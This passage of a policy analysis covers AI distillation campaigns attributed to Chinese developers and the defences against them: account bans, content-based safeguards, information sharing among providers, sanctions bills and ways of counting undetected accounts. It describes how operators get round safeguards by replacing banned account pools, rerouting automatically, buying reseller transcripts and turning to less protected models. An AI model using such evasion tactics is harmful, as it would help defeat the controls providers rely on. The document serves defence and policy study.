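Altered answers may be worth using against a cluster of accounts that the provider has already tied to a fraudulent operator. A provider that confident could usually ban the cluster instead and avoid the risk to everyone else, but banned operators come back, which is the best argument for altering answers.

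### What happened after the bans

After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba returned with a second. At the $5 per account assumed above, replacing the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool would have cost about $25,000. At the illustrative prices, three million programming tasks, roughly the number of exchanges on Alibaba's busiest day, would cost ten times as much. The American agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

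This is called displacement. The ban still had some value, since Alibaba lost the accounts and had to use its reserve. But Anthropic doesn't say how much the traffic fell or how long the second pool lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban delayed Alibaba by an afternoon or a month.

Zhipu's failure with Fable, Anthropic's strongest model, which Anthropic also reported, is better evidence of deterrence. The safeguards that made Zhipu give up checked the content of requests, so opening more accounts would not have helped. But Zhipu then turned to less protected models. It used Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers of another American company's model, which helped Zhipu copy that company's model.

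Reuters later found some evidence that safeguards were slowing Zhipu down. Its story, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reports that the company planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It had just released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches the performance of models about three to four times as large. The evidence that safeguards contributed to the delay is thin because it comes from a single unnamed source, though that source is apparently not an American provider with an interest in promoting its own defences.

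### Sharing evidence with competitors

An operator who spreads requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini may look unremarkable to each provider. If Anthropic bans a group of accounts and shares their payment details and the instruction they repeated, OpenAI can search for both before it has enough evidence of its own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April.

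The companies are also competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. A joint decision to refuse certain customers could look like a boycott. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that uncertainty over the rules was limiting the exchange of information, but argues that sharing narrow technical evidence would probably pass the usual test, in which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Company lawyers would still have to assess each case, and cautious ones will slow the sharing.

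There is a precedent. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing cybersecurity information, and the next year Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. An employee of the Law Reform Institute wrote the article, and the institute has asked the agencies for a similar statement on distillation.

Such a statement should stay narrow to protect customers as well as competition. Providers can exchange card fingerprints and network addresses without exchanging conversations. But if all of them act on the same mistaken report, an innocent customer could lose access to every leading model at once. A provider that receives a report should therefore investigate it before banning the customer.

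### Contracts, crimes and sanctions

A provider's terms of service let it close an account without going to court. Suing for damages is harder, because the provider has to find the defendant, and the name on the account is often false. A civil suit can still disrupt an operation, as when Microsoft sued Storm-2139 and seized a website under an American court's jurisdiction.

Fraudulent access also gives prosecutors a better case than they would have against the programmers who used Chipotle's public assistant. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that charges under the federal computer fraud statute fit more directly than trade-secret charges, since it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be a trade secret. Either way, the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China. The article also cites a proposal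 to make it a crime to distil a model in deliberate breach of its terms. Unless Congress drafted such a law carefully, it could cover American researchers who use accounts in their own names to train open models on a commercial model's answers.

In a memorandum dated 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House blamed foreign entities, mostly in China, for industrial-scale copying. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". The administration promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible for the copying. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the measures reasonable but doubted that they would stop Chinese developers, and regretted that the memo did not mention restrictions on chip exports.

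The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify the companies responsible and publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo in which the think tank IAPS criticises the bill for not dealing with antitrust or data privacy. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

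A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing. The bill covers only attackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

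As of October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would not be enough. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and more than a year later, by Anthropic's account, the company was using fake accounts to copy Claude. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but resellers of model access who accept yuan have little reason to check whether a customer is listed.

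Freezing assets would be a stronger measure with wider side effects. Just Security points out that it would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese models with public weights. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has also required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The rule affects both honest and dishonest training. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

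### Will the resellers adapt?

Copying a model is harder to detect when the developer buys transcripts from a reseller, because the provider sees only the reseller's customers asking for help with their own work. These customers aren't trying to copy anything, so their requests don't show the fixed instructions, narrow subjects or synchronised traffic that a provider could detect. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while the purchase of other people's conversations remains hard to catch. A provider can still try to close the reseller's accounts, but ordinary demand for access gives the reseller a reason to open more.

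Bought transcripts are in some ways inferior to responses a developer collects by sending its own requests, because then it can choose the tasks, ask for grades and repeat a question many times. The logs contain whatever the customers happened to want, along with their mistakes and private information. Making copiers buy logs instead of collecting responses directly therefore probably reduces what they can learn, even if the number of exchanges stays the same.

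The evidence suggests that defences will probably make copying slower and more expensive, but won't end it. Banning accounts seems weak on its own because new ones are cheap. It is more promising to combine bans with quick detection, more expensive accounts and refusals based on content, since an operator can't get past all of these just by buying more accounts. But the protections have to cover every model worth copying, including older models and those of competitors.

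### What outsiders can check

Almost all figures in this field count only the misuse that providers detected. If Anthropic reports more exchanges this year than last, copying may have increased or its detectors may have improved.

A provider could roughly estimate how many accounts it missed. Suppose a search based on payments finds 600 accounts in a campaign, and a separate search based on prompts finds 400, including 240 that the payment search also found. The payment search therefore found 60 percent of the accounts that the prompt search found. If it also found 60 percent of all the accounts in the campaign, there were 1,000. The two searches together found 760, so 240 would remain undiscovered.

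Ecologists use much the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low if operators who hide their payments well also disguise their prompts well, and it can't include copying from purchased logs. It would still be more informative than the number caught. Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns contains no such estimate.

Outsiders can check some things themselves by buying access from resellers, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by reading what Chinese organisations publish. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American models' output. This supports the general claim without relying on the providers, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's count for any company.

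Providers could also publish more evidence. For the dating-app network, Anthropic released web domains, app package names and a network address, which other companies can look for in their own records. It gave no comparable list for the distillation campaigns. Publishing one would help the campaigns' operators see how Anthropic had found them, but an independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence instead. The model theft bill would have the government investigate the campaigns and report to Congress, which would add a second, though hardly neutral, examiner.

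The number of innocent customers affected is just as hard to find out. Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts it closed for distillation belonged to legitimate users. It could publish the number of successful appeals, but that would leave out everyone who gave up and went to a competitor.
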